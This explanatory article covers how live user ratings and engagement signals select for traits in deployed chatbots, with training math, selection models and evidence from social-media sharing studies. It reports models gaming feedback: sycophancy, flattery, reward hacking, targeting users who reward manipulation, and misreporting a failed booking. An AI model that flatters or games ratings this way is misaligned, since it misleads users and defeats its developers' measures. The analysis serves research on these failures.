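# What live user feedback selects for in deployed language models

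## How user feedback reaches a model

Live user feedback is the evidence that ordinary users of a released chatbot leave about its replies. Some of it is deliberate, like a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers. The rest is behaviour that a company reads as approval, such as sending another message or coming back the next day. Companies use some of this data to train the model and some to decide which of several models the public gets. Over many rounds, this process selects for features that users rate higher, and replies with those features become more common whether or not anyone at the company wanted them. Which features spread depends on what people like and on how the company turns their feedback into changes to the model.

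### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. It can continue almost any document, but it isn't in the habit of answering questions. If a user asks for a soup recipe, it may well continue with more requests for soup recipes. Developers first address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on example replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples used for ChatGPT as "ideal responses" written by humans or existing models.

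Examples only go so far, since it is much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. So developers train a second model on people's judgments. This reward model takes a conversation and a reply and returns a number, which should be higher for replies that people prefer. The usual recipe is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

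P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance that A is preferred, a one-point lead for A gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score on its own means little. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how this caused a problem when average scores were used to find difficult prompts. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so the method picked role-play and romantic prompts at four times their proper share.

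A user's thumbs-up rates a single reply, with no alternative to compare it against. A reward model trained on such data is a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the probability that a reply will draw the reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also at Meta, tested how much accuracy a model loses when trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired preferences, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, labelled the other 1 or 0 and trained on what remained. The resulting model ranked pairs only about 3 percent less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. The small loss is reassuring about the method but less so about live feedback, because the labels in that dataset came from people whose task was to judge, while real users rate only the replies they feel like rating.

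Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and training makes the high scorers more likely and the low scorers less likely. OpenAI combines many signals here (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it), and their relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out at the end. Left alone, the process would chase the score anywhere, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the one that training started from:

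objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the replies that the trained model writes and averages the logarithm of how much more likely each one is than under the reference model. A reply that has become ten times as likely contributes a penalty of about 2.3β, which the extra reward has to offset. The penalty ignores the direction of a shift, so a shift towards flattery is penalised as much as an equal shift towards accuracy. In the Meta character project, the reference was a moving average of the starting model and later versions. It lagged behind the model being trained, which presumably limited the speed of drift more than its total extent.

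The leash matters because the score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the score through a feature that correlates with high ratings but not with what the ratings were meant to measure. For instance, one of Han and colleagues' models learned to say "bye" too often because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is reward hacking if the developers hoped the ratings would reflect helpfulness but they partly reflected agreement.

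### What users leave behind

Live signals include explicit signals, which are deliberate ratings, and engagement signals, which are behaviour whose meaning a company has to guess. The table covers the signals that OpenAI and Meta describe.

| Signal | What it records | How much of it there is |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one reply, with no reason attached | Only replies that someone chooses to rate |
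| Heart reaction | Warmth towards one reply | About 1 reply in 1,000 on Meta AI |
| Written complaint | What went wrong, in the user's words | Only from users willing to type it |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies to the same prompt the user prefers | Only where the product shows two replies |
| Regenerating | A wish for another version, out of annoyance or curiosity | Only when a user asks for one |
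| Continuing | A further message, within 10 minutes in Meta's definition | A yes or no for every reply |
| Retention | Whether the user is still active later, on days 8 to 14 in Meta's definition | One value per user, across all the replies that person saw |

The figure for hearts comes from Han and colleagues, and companies seldom publish such rates. The team trained its reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand replies, it takes roughly 100 million replies to gather that many. The other 900,000 examples were labeled 0, which meant only that nobody had left a heart, so a correct answer that the user read and used without leaving one got the same label as an answer that annoyed them. Hearts were also more common in certain kinds of chat, including emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing.

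Engagement signals exist for every reply or every user, but they are hard to interpret. A person may send another message because they enjoyed the last reply, or because it missed the point and they have to ask again. Retention is closer to what a company cares about commercially, but it is only known a week or more later and can't be attributed to any one reply. Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to model for reasons like these.

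### Reward, filter and release test

Feedback can enter this process at three places, most directly as a reward in training. Han and colleagues added a score for predicted heart reactions to separate scores for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it rolled back within days because the model had become sycophantic. When feedback is used this way, every training step pushes the model towards whatever the reward model has learned to associate with approval, even where that association is wrong. Nie and colleagues concluded that their own models of user behaviour were too easy to exploit to be used as rewards.

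They used those models to filter training data through rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several replies and a reward model scores them. The best reply goes into the next fine-tuning set if its score clears a threshold, and otherwise the prompt is dropped. In the character project, the ranking relied mainly on a model of annotators' preferences, with predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue as extra terms. Best-of-N sampling has no threshold and always keeps the top-scoring of N replies. Han and colleagues used N = 4 and trained on the top replies.

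Choosing the highest-scoring of just four replies selects quite strongly for what the reward model prefers. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies contain a compliment, and the reward model always scores a complimentary reply above a plain one. The chance that all four replies are plain is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41 percent, so after one round 59 percent of the winning replies contain a compliment. The next model is trained on these winning replies.

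The third place feedback enters is the release decision. Before a company ships a new version, it usually runs an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new model and others the current one and comparing what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Meta's character team typically gave each version 10 percent of traffic and compared them over a week on two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth can rise when a model drives light users away, because they drop out of the average, which is a good reason to read it alongside breadth.

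Release tests let user feedback influence which model the public gets, even when no user ratings are used in training. For example, a company might train four candidate models only on the judgments of paid annotators, and one might happen to flatter slightly more than the others because of its data mix. If users give that candidate more thumbs-up, the company releases it. Release tests can also influence the choice of training method. Nie and colleagues changed their reinforcement learning algorithm after an A/B test in which the new one raised engagement breadth by about 1.5 percent.

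This kind of selection is cruder than training. It makes one choice among a few models, whereas training makes thousands of small adjustments, and it can only work on differences that the candidates already have. It is also noisy when the signal is rare. If each arm has a million replies and one in a thousand gets a heart, each arm collects about 1,000 hearts, and chance alone will often produce a gap of several percent between two identical models. A gap has to reach roughly 9 percent to be statistically significant by the usual standard. However, a release test compares whole models, including features that no reward model measures.

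A reward model can also screen candidate models before the test. Han and colleagues used one to score candidates on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and proposed blocking any model whose predicted heart reactions fell. They proposed using this screen only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

### Users and paid annotators

Most of these methods were developed for paid annotators, who judge replies from a different position than users do. A user who asks a chatbot whether to send a furious letter to their landlord has a grievance and perhaps a draft they are proud of. An annotator who reads the same conversation has neither, and loses nothing if the better reply is "wait until tomorrow". Annotators also have guidelines. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google's reviewers assess whether a reply was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a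 better one. Users get no such instructions. They have no duty to check whether an answer is true before rating it, and often they asked because they did not know the answer themselves.

Another difference is that the model has the user's own account of the quarrel and, in products with a memory feature, may have months of earlier conversations. So it can tailor its reply to the person who will rate it. OpenAI reported that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

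Annotators are not a gold standard either. Han and colleagues based their method on the concern that expert annotators may not share users' priorities. That concern seems fair, because a user knows better than an annotator whether a reply solved their problem. Annotators also judge what their employer asks them to. In Meta's character project, they ranked pairs of replies by how engaging the replies were, a criterion much closer to what users reward than to factual accuracy.

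### What the companies disclose

The large companies all reserve the right to train on consumer chats, and they often apply separate rules to ratings. OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

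Anthropic, which makes Claude, has moved closer to this position. At the end of 2024, it did not train on customer data by default, except in cases such as a user clicking thumbs up or down, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that the 2025 terms allow training unless the user opts out, and that chats users report through feedback can be used even then. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after removing the user's ID.

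Google can train its models on a user's saved chats and feedback while a setting called Keep Activity is on. If the setting is off and the user sends feedback, Google also receives up to the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies. Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis. It lists "human ratings" among the labels that the data may carry, but doesn't specify whose ratings they are.

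At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rating a response with one tap can make the conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Rated conversations are nearly the only ones available from users who have opted out, so their ratings determine which conversations are included as well as how they are labeled.

Companies have disclosed little about whether and how they use the ratings they have permission to use. Meta's two papers describe particular systems in detail. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in one update, but it did not publish their weight. Anthropic's and Google's policies do not specify whether a rating serves as a reward, a filter or a bug report for an engineer to read. Regulation has not yet filled this gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must disclose whether they trained on user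 interactions, and from which services. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names ChatGPT and Codex as sources of user data but does not mention ratings. The European form also has no question about release tests, so a company could truthfully declare that it trained on no user data even if it used thumbs ratings to choose which model to release.

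## Theory: what selecting on ratings should favour

Some effects of selecting on ratings follow from arithmetic alone. The central rule is the Price equation, which George Price derived to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It applies equally to chatbot replies, with ratings in place of offspring.

### The covariance rule

Suppose a developer collects a large number of replies, keeps each one with a probability proportional to its rating w, and trains the next model to imitate the ones that are left. Let z be any measurable feature, such as length, or 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. Before the filtering, the average of z is mean(z). Afterwards each reply counts in proportion to its rating, so the average is mean(wz) / mean(w). The difference between the two is the Price equation:

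change in mean(z) = Cov(w, z) / mean(w)

The covariance is mean(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z). If replies with more of the feature tend to get higher ratings, the covariance is positive and the feature spreads, whether or not it helps the user.

The full Price equation has a second term for traits that change between parent and offspring. In training, this term covers whatever stops the new model from copying the surviving replies exactly, such as other training data. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives many common learning algorithms from the same equation. He stresses that the equation is a way of accounting for change and not an empirical hypothesis, so researchers still have to measure which features users reward.

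Suppose that when users state something false, a model agrees with them in 20 percent of its replies and corrects them in the rest. Users give a thumbs-up to 0.9 percent of the agreeing replies and 0.6 percent of the correcting ones, so the average is 0.66 percent. The covariance between a yes-or-no feature and ratings is the share of replies with the feature, times the share without it, times the gap in average ratings between the two groups. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048, and dividing by the average rating of 0.66 gives a rise in agreement of about 7 percentage points. If the developer trains the next model only on replies with a thumbs-up, 27 percent of its replies will agree. Four more rounds with the same thumbs-up rates raise the share to 36, 46, 56 and about 65 percent.

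More than 99 percent of replies of either kind got no thumbs-up, but this doesn't weaken the selection. Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two thumbs-up rates, 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which would be the same if the rates were 90 and 60 percent. Rare ratings only mean the company needs more replies to collect enough ratings. Mixing in other data has a much larger effect. If half of each round's training data came from the original model, the share of replies that agree would level off at 29 percent.

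Reinforcement learning leads to a similar place. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the model that maximises the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β:

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β)

Here π₀ is the reference model's probability of writing the reply and r is the reward. If agreeing replies score 0.2 higher than correcting ones and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. This is close to the factor of 7.6 from five rounds of filtering, so the share of agreeing replies again ends up at about 65 percent. Differentiating the formula shows that mean(z) rises at the rate Cov(z, r) as 1/β increases, which is the counterpart of the Price equation. In the example, this rate starts at 0.032, peaks at 0.05 when half of the replies agree, and then falls.

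Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that retraining on the outputs users pick can be exactly equivalent to KL-penalised training. In their setup, users pick one of several outputs, as they do when the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures, and the next model learns from the picks. When users choose among a very large number of outputs, t rounds of this are equivalent to KL-penalised training with β = 1/t. A company that retrains each version on the previous version's best-rated replies is therefore, in effect, weakening the KL penalty a little each time, even if it never uses ratings as a reward.

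The strength of selection depends heavily on how the reward is scaled. If the reward is the raw probability of a thumbs-up, the gap in the example is 0.003, and training with β = 0.1 moves the share from 20 to 20.5 percent. If the reward is the log-odds of that probability, the gap is 0.41 and the share rises to 94 percent. The ratings and the penalty are the same in both cases, so an outsider would also need to know the reward scale to tell how strongly the company was selecting.

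Features can also spread without users caring about them. Suppose half of the agreeing replies and a tenth of the correcting ones open with "Great point", and the phrase itself has no effect on ratings. Its share of replies still rises from 18 percent to 36 percent after five rounds, because agreeing replies become more common. By the same rule, average benefit to the user rises if helpful replies get more thumbs-up. This can happen in the same rounds in which agreement spreads, so a model can become more useful and more sycophantic at once.

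### When training amplifies agreement

The example assumed that agreement earns more thumbs-up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when preference training would produce such a gap. With weak optimisation, a model endorses more false claims if the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, this happens when the log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive on average across pairs of replies.

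This condition is stricter than a majority preference for agreement, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Imagine ten pairs in which raters choose between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. In nine pairs, 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply. In the tenth, only 1 percent do, perhaps because the agreeing reply endorses a dangerous drug dose. The nine mild preferences add up to 3.6 in log-odds and the one strong rejection subtracts 4.6, so the reward model favours correction on average.

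To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences, which no amount of data can remove. More data would indeed only give a more precise estimate of the same tilt. But "structural" seems too strong, because the same selection made the model more truthful on most of these prompts.

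Live users may reward sycophancy more than annotators do, because almost every thumbs-up on a chatbot comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, since someone who has a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it.

The starting model also matters. If it agrees with false claims in 1 percent of replies instead of 20, five rounds of the same filtering raise that share only to 7 percent. If a company could detect agreement reliably, it could also subtract 0.2 from the reward of every agreeing reply, which would hold the share in the reinforcement learning example at 20 percent.

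### Why strong optimisation is worse

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The covariance rule helps explain why. A developer can only check how ratings relate to benefit in replies the current model writes, and training changes what the model writes.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a proxy scores typical replies correctly but a few rare ones incorrectly. Suppose one reply in 1,000 tells the user that their first business plan will make them a billionaire, and the proxy scores it one point above a sensible reply. A check of 300 randomly chosen replies would probably include none of these. Training with β = 0.5 raises their share to 0.7 percent, which a company might never notice, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 96 percent.

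Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured this kind of failure by using one reward model in place of the human. They trained a proxy on that model's preferences, then optimised against the proxy. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, its true score, given by the first reward model, rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence. The penalty seems to help mostly by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

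More data allows more optimisation, but not much more. In a similar experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent. These results concern errors in predicting preferences. With live feedback, ratings also differ from the user's benefit, and collecting more of them does not reduce that difference.

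How badly a proxy fails depends on its largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the score as the true goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the very top replies. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the top scores consist mostly of error and the goal stops improving. It can even sink towards its minimum if the worst replies have the largest errors. Flattery plausibly leads to these failures, because an answer about a tax form can only be so useful but can praise the person asking almost without limit.

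### Who rates, and in what state of mind

A thumbs-up rate depends on both whether users approve of a reply and whether they bother to rate it. Suppose 60 percent of users approve of the reply they got, whether it agreed with them or corrected them. If 1.5 percent of users who were agreed with leave a rating, but only 1 percent of those who were corrected do, the thumbs-up rates are 0.9 and 0.6 percent. These are the rates in the worked example, so agreement would climb to 65 percent even though users approve of both kinds of reply equally. Counting thumbs-up as a share of all ratings would fix this case, because that share is 60 percent for both.

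Ratings are a less reliable guide to what benefits users if the people who rate differ from those who don't. If 5 percent of users rate 20 times as often as everyone else, they cast about half of all ratings. Even people who rate honestly can misjudge what benefits them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users may reward validation, may rate before any harm appears, and may not see what the chatbot did, for instance when it says it has booked a flight but the booking failed. Selection on ratings can also favour a behaviour that lowers ratings on average, because a model can learn to recognise from the conversation which users reward that behaviour and use it with them.

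Engagement signals raise a different problem, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take it away. In their model of an online platform, each user has a considered self and an impulsive self. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. Items it wants are worth v on average, and each item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the considered self has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on anyway, with probability p at each item. This gives:

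expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With W = 1 and v = 2, the numbers come out like this:

| q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that sees sessions double from 5 items to 10 can't tell whether it has doubled the benefit to its users or eliminated it. If it keeps raising p, engagement climbs until the net benefit reaches zero, and just beyond that point users quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so the failure comes from reading behaviour as preference, not from greed. In their model, when a stronger pull comes with more valuable content, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

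The model fits a long chat with a companion bot better than a single question about a spreadsheet. It also suggests that retention is a weak safeguard. Users in the model come back as long as they expect any net benefit, so their return doesn't show how large that benefit is. Giving a thumbs-up is more deliberate than sending another message, but a user can do it before acting on the advice, while still enjoying the reply.

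### From sharing to rating

Researchers have studied what people share online for much longer than how they rate chatbots. How much of that research applies to ratings depends on why people share. According to *What Gets Shared, and Why?* (Berger, 2025), people share partly to look interesting or well informed, to bond with others and to persuade them. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) attributes the spread of moral outrage to group identity, the attention that moral emotion attracts and the design of platforms.

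Most of this doesn't apply to a thumbs-up, because the user has no audience to impress and no group to please. The reply also doesn't have to compete for attention as a post in a feed does, because the user asked for it. But a chatbot's reply is often about the user's own essay, marriage or symptoms, while an article that people share is usually about someone else. Berger notes that people also share things to see themselves in a certain light. That motive doesn't require an audience, and it should be at least as strong when the reply is about the user.

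The evidence on how much an audience matters is mixed. Barasch and Berger (2014) found that audience size alone changes what people share. But *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found that engagement with reputationally risky posts did not increase when X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing who had liked a post. Its survey also found no overall change in people's willingness to like such posts, although those who had heard about the new policy from the news or on X reported being more willing. Private approval may resemble public approval more than the list of motives suggests.

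Four predictions follow, and each could turn out to be wrong.

Arousal is how activating an emotion is. It is high for anger, anxiety and awe, and low for sadness and contentment. People share arousing articles more, so excited or alarmed replies should get more thumbs-up than calm replies with the same content. This prediction could fail because arousal may also make people more likely to give a thumbs-down. Many users also come to a chatbot to calm down or to get something done. People may share an alarming story about a stranger's illness, but they dislike being alarmed about their own, so ratings may favour excited replies but not anxious ones.

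Moral-emotional language means words that express both a moral judgment and a feeling, such as "shameful" or "evil". *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, reports that each additional such word goes with about 12 percent more sharing. The prediction for chatbots is that users who describe a quarrel will give higher ratings to replies that condemn the other side in such words. But no group is watching a chatbot conversation, so the words may add nothing, and users may be rewarding the reply only for taking their side. A fair test would compare replies that side with the user equally and differ only in their moral-emotional language. If the ratings are the same, the prediction is wrong.

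For novelty, meaning how far a message differs from what its reader has already seen, the prediction is nearly the reverse of the finding on sharing. People get credit for passing on something new, but a user who rates one reply cannot see that millions of others received the same phrase. A compliment that feels personal can therefore win thumbs-up from many users, and replies should become more alike across users even if each user likes novelty. Ferbach and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since repeated selection in their model leaves only the highest-scoring outputs. The prediction could fail because regular users notice repetition. They may rate a compliment lower once they have read it fifty times, which would stop it from spreading further. The size of this effect depends on how many of the ratings come from regular users, because newcomers have never seen the phrase before.

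Accuracy should raise ratings mainly where users can check it before they rate. Users can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks about a medieval treaty may have only the tone of the answer to judge by. So the covariance between ratings and accuracy should be clearly positive for code and close to zero for obscure facts, and it could be negative where the truth contradicts something the user has just said. There are decent reasons to doubt this prediction. People share things to entertain or to score a point, but they usually ask a chatbot a question because they need the answer, so they have a reason to care whether it is right. They may also learn to recognise careful replies even when they can't check the facts, and rate them higher.

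## Observational studies of what people share

The predictions about arousal, moral-emotional language, novelty and accuracy come largely from records of what people emailed, retweeted or shared. Researchers measure a feature of each message, count how often people passed it on, and use regression to compare messages that are similar in other ways. They don't randomly assign features such as anger to messages, so a feature associated with more sharing may not cause it.

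### Emotion and usefulness

The best-known evidence on arousal comes from *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011). A crawler visited the New York Times home page every 15 minutes between late August and the end of November 2008 and recorded 6,956 articles. About 20 percent reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Software counted the positive and negative words in every article. Human raters also scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for how much anger, anxiety, awe and sadness each one evoked.

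An article one standard deviation higher in anger, but otherwise average, was 34 percent more likely to make the list, so a 20 percent chance would rise to about 27 percent. The increase was 30 percent for awe and 21 percent for anxiety, while sadness lowered the chance by 16 percent. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness can't explain their opposite effects. Berger and Milkman explain the difference by arousal, because anger prepares people to act and sadness does the reverse. Overall, positive articles were also more likely to make the list than negative ones.

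These estimates control for how long an article spent in each part of the home page, where it appeared in print, its length, the author's fame, and how useful, interesting and surprising raters found it. Usefulness raised the chance by 30 percent, as much as awe did. On blogs, though, useful articles did slightly worse than others. In a survey, most readers said they had last shared an article with a friend or relative, so being useful to one particular person may help an article get emailed but not blogged about.

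When Berger and Milkman also controlled for the article's topic, the coefficient for usefulness shrank by about half, and the coefficient for sadness shrank by almost a third and was no longer significant at the usual level. The coefficients for anger and awe were less affected. Three experiments with fewer than 50 people each had similar results. Participants said they were more willing to share a story in a funnier or angrier version, and less willing to share a sadder one.

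The study period may also have affected the results, because it included a financial crisis and a presidential election. One article that scored high on anger was about Wall Street bonuses, and one that scored high on anxiety reported the worst single-day fall in stocks in two decades. Readers had good reasons to forward those stories whatever their tone.

### The dispute over moral-emotional words

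Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words, to count three kinds of words in each tweet. Moral words, such as "duty", appear only in the first dictionary, and emotional words, such as "fear", appear only in the second. The 159 moral-emotional words, such as "hate", appear in both. They controlled for the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the author, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video.

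Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19 percent more retweets on gun control, 17 percent more on same-sex marriage and 24 percent more on climate change. These increases compound, so at the average of 20 percent, a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get 12 with one such word and about 17 with three. Purely moral words had no detectable association with retweets on two of the topics and were associated with only 4 percent more on climate change.

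These results only partly fit the arousal account. Sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, just as sad New York Times articles were emailed less often. But anger was associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage, where most of the conversation was celebratory. In the same-sex marriage discussion, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 percent more retweets and each negative one with 13 percent fewer. Users apparently preferred tweets that suited the mood of the discussion. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among those who didn't.

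Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the results on the original data and then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. For comparison, they also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. The table shows the change in sharing associated with each additional word or letter, before controlling for the author's followers and similar factors.

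| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear effect | −11% |

The moral-emotional effect appeared on only two of the six topics and reversed on a third. When Burton and colleagues added the original controls, it disappeared for Covid-19 as well. On five topics, the letters predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words alone. For the three largest datasets, the team also ran dozens of regressions, varying which defensible controls they used and how many extremely popular tweets they left out. Depending on those choices, the same method could produce a positive effect, a negative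 one or none.

Tweet length probably explains the result for the letter X, since longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also attract more retweets. Longer tweets also contain more moral-emotional words, and the original analysis did not control for length. With a hundred thousand tweets, even a weak confounder like this can produce a highly significant result. The dictionaries are another weak point. They separated moral tweets from other tweets fairly well in discussions of #MeToo, but did hardly better than chance on a set of hateful messages.

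Brady and colleagues later repeated the original study on 849,266 new messages, using a preregistered analysis plan, and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 percent more sharing. They then pooled 27 studies from five independent laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, to get the average of 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 19 percent. The effect also appeared when they used GPT-3.5 instead of a dictionary to measure moral-emotional content.

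This is good evidence that the correlation is usually positive, though smaller than in the first study. It doesn't resolve the objection about causes, since 27 correlational studies can all have the same confounder. An average of 12 percent is also compatible with no effect or a negative effect on some topics.

### Posts about political opponents

A simpler feature, mention of the opposing political side, correlates much more strongly with sharing. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) counted politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "conservative" in 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other side was associated with 67 percent more sharing, after controlling for the account's follower count and for links, pictures and video. The figure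 was 41 percent for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress.

By comparison, each negative word was associated with 14 percent more sharing, each moral-emotional word with 10 percent more, and each positive word with 5 percent less. References to the author's own side had no clear association with sharing on average.

The paper's title refers to animosity, but the researchers counted names and labels for the out-group. For example, one of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet announced only that President Trump had been impeached. It got more than 80,000 shares, and probably would have in almost any wording. The evidence for animosity comes from Facebook's reaction buttons. Each additional out-group word in a post was associated with about twice as many angry reactions.

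Newsworthiness may explain part of the 67 percent. Naming the other side's most famous politicians was associated with 82 percent more sharing, but using names from the full list of its members of Congress was associated with only 43 percent more. Newsworthiness probably doesn't explain everything, because general labels such as "leftist" are not news events, yet they were associated with 91 percent more sharing.

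The choice of signal also seems to matter a great deal. References to the author's own side were associated with 57 percent more "love" reactions but did not reliably increase sharing. References to the other side increased sharing but had no clear effect on love reactions. A platform that ranked posts by love reactions would therefore promote different posts from one that ranked them by shares, even if both had the same users and posts. Chatbot companies that collect hearts are closer to the platform that ranks by love reactions.

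### True and false rumours

The main study of novelty and accuracy is *The spread of true and false news online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in 2018. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is a tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. Each cascade carried a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people posted or retweeted these claims.

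People were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, after controls for the original author's follower count, activity, account age and verified status. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Removing suspected bots did not change the conclusions.

To measure novelty, Vosoughi and colleagues sampled tweets that had reached about 5,000 users in the 60 days before they spread a rumour. They used a statistical model to represent each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, and counted a rumour as novel if its mixture was far from those of the earlier tweets, as measured by the KL divergence and two similar quantities. False rumours were more novel than true ones on these measures. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

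This supports a link between novelty and sharing, but Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that novelty caused the retweets. Their measure of novelty is also coarse because it compares topics, so a wild new allegation about a politician could score as familiar to someone who reads about that politician every day.

The result on accuracy comes from comparing false rumours with true ones, and a fact-checker had found nearly all of them worth investigating. A second sample, of rumours that the fact-checking organisations had not covered, gave similar results. But neither sample represents ordinary accurate news, such as a train timetable change or a football score, so the study can't establish that people prefer falsehood in general, though people often read it that way.

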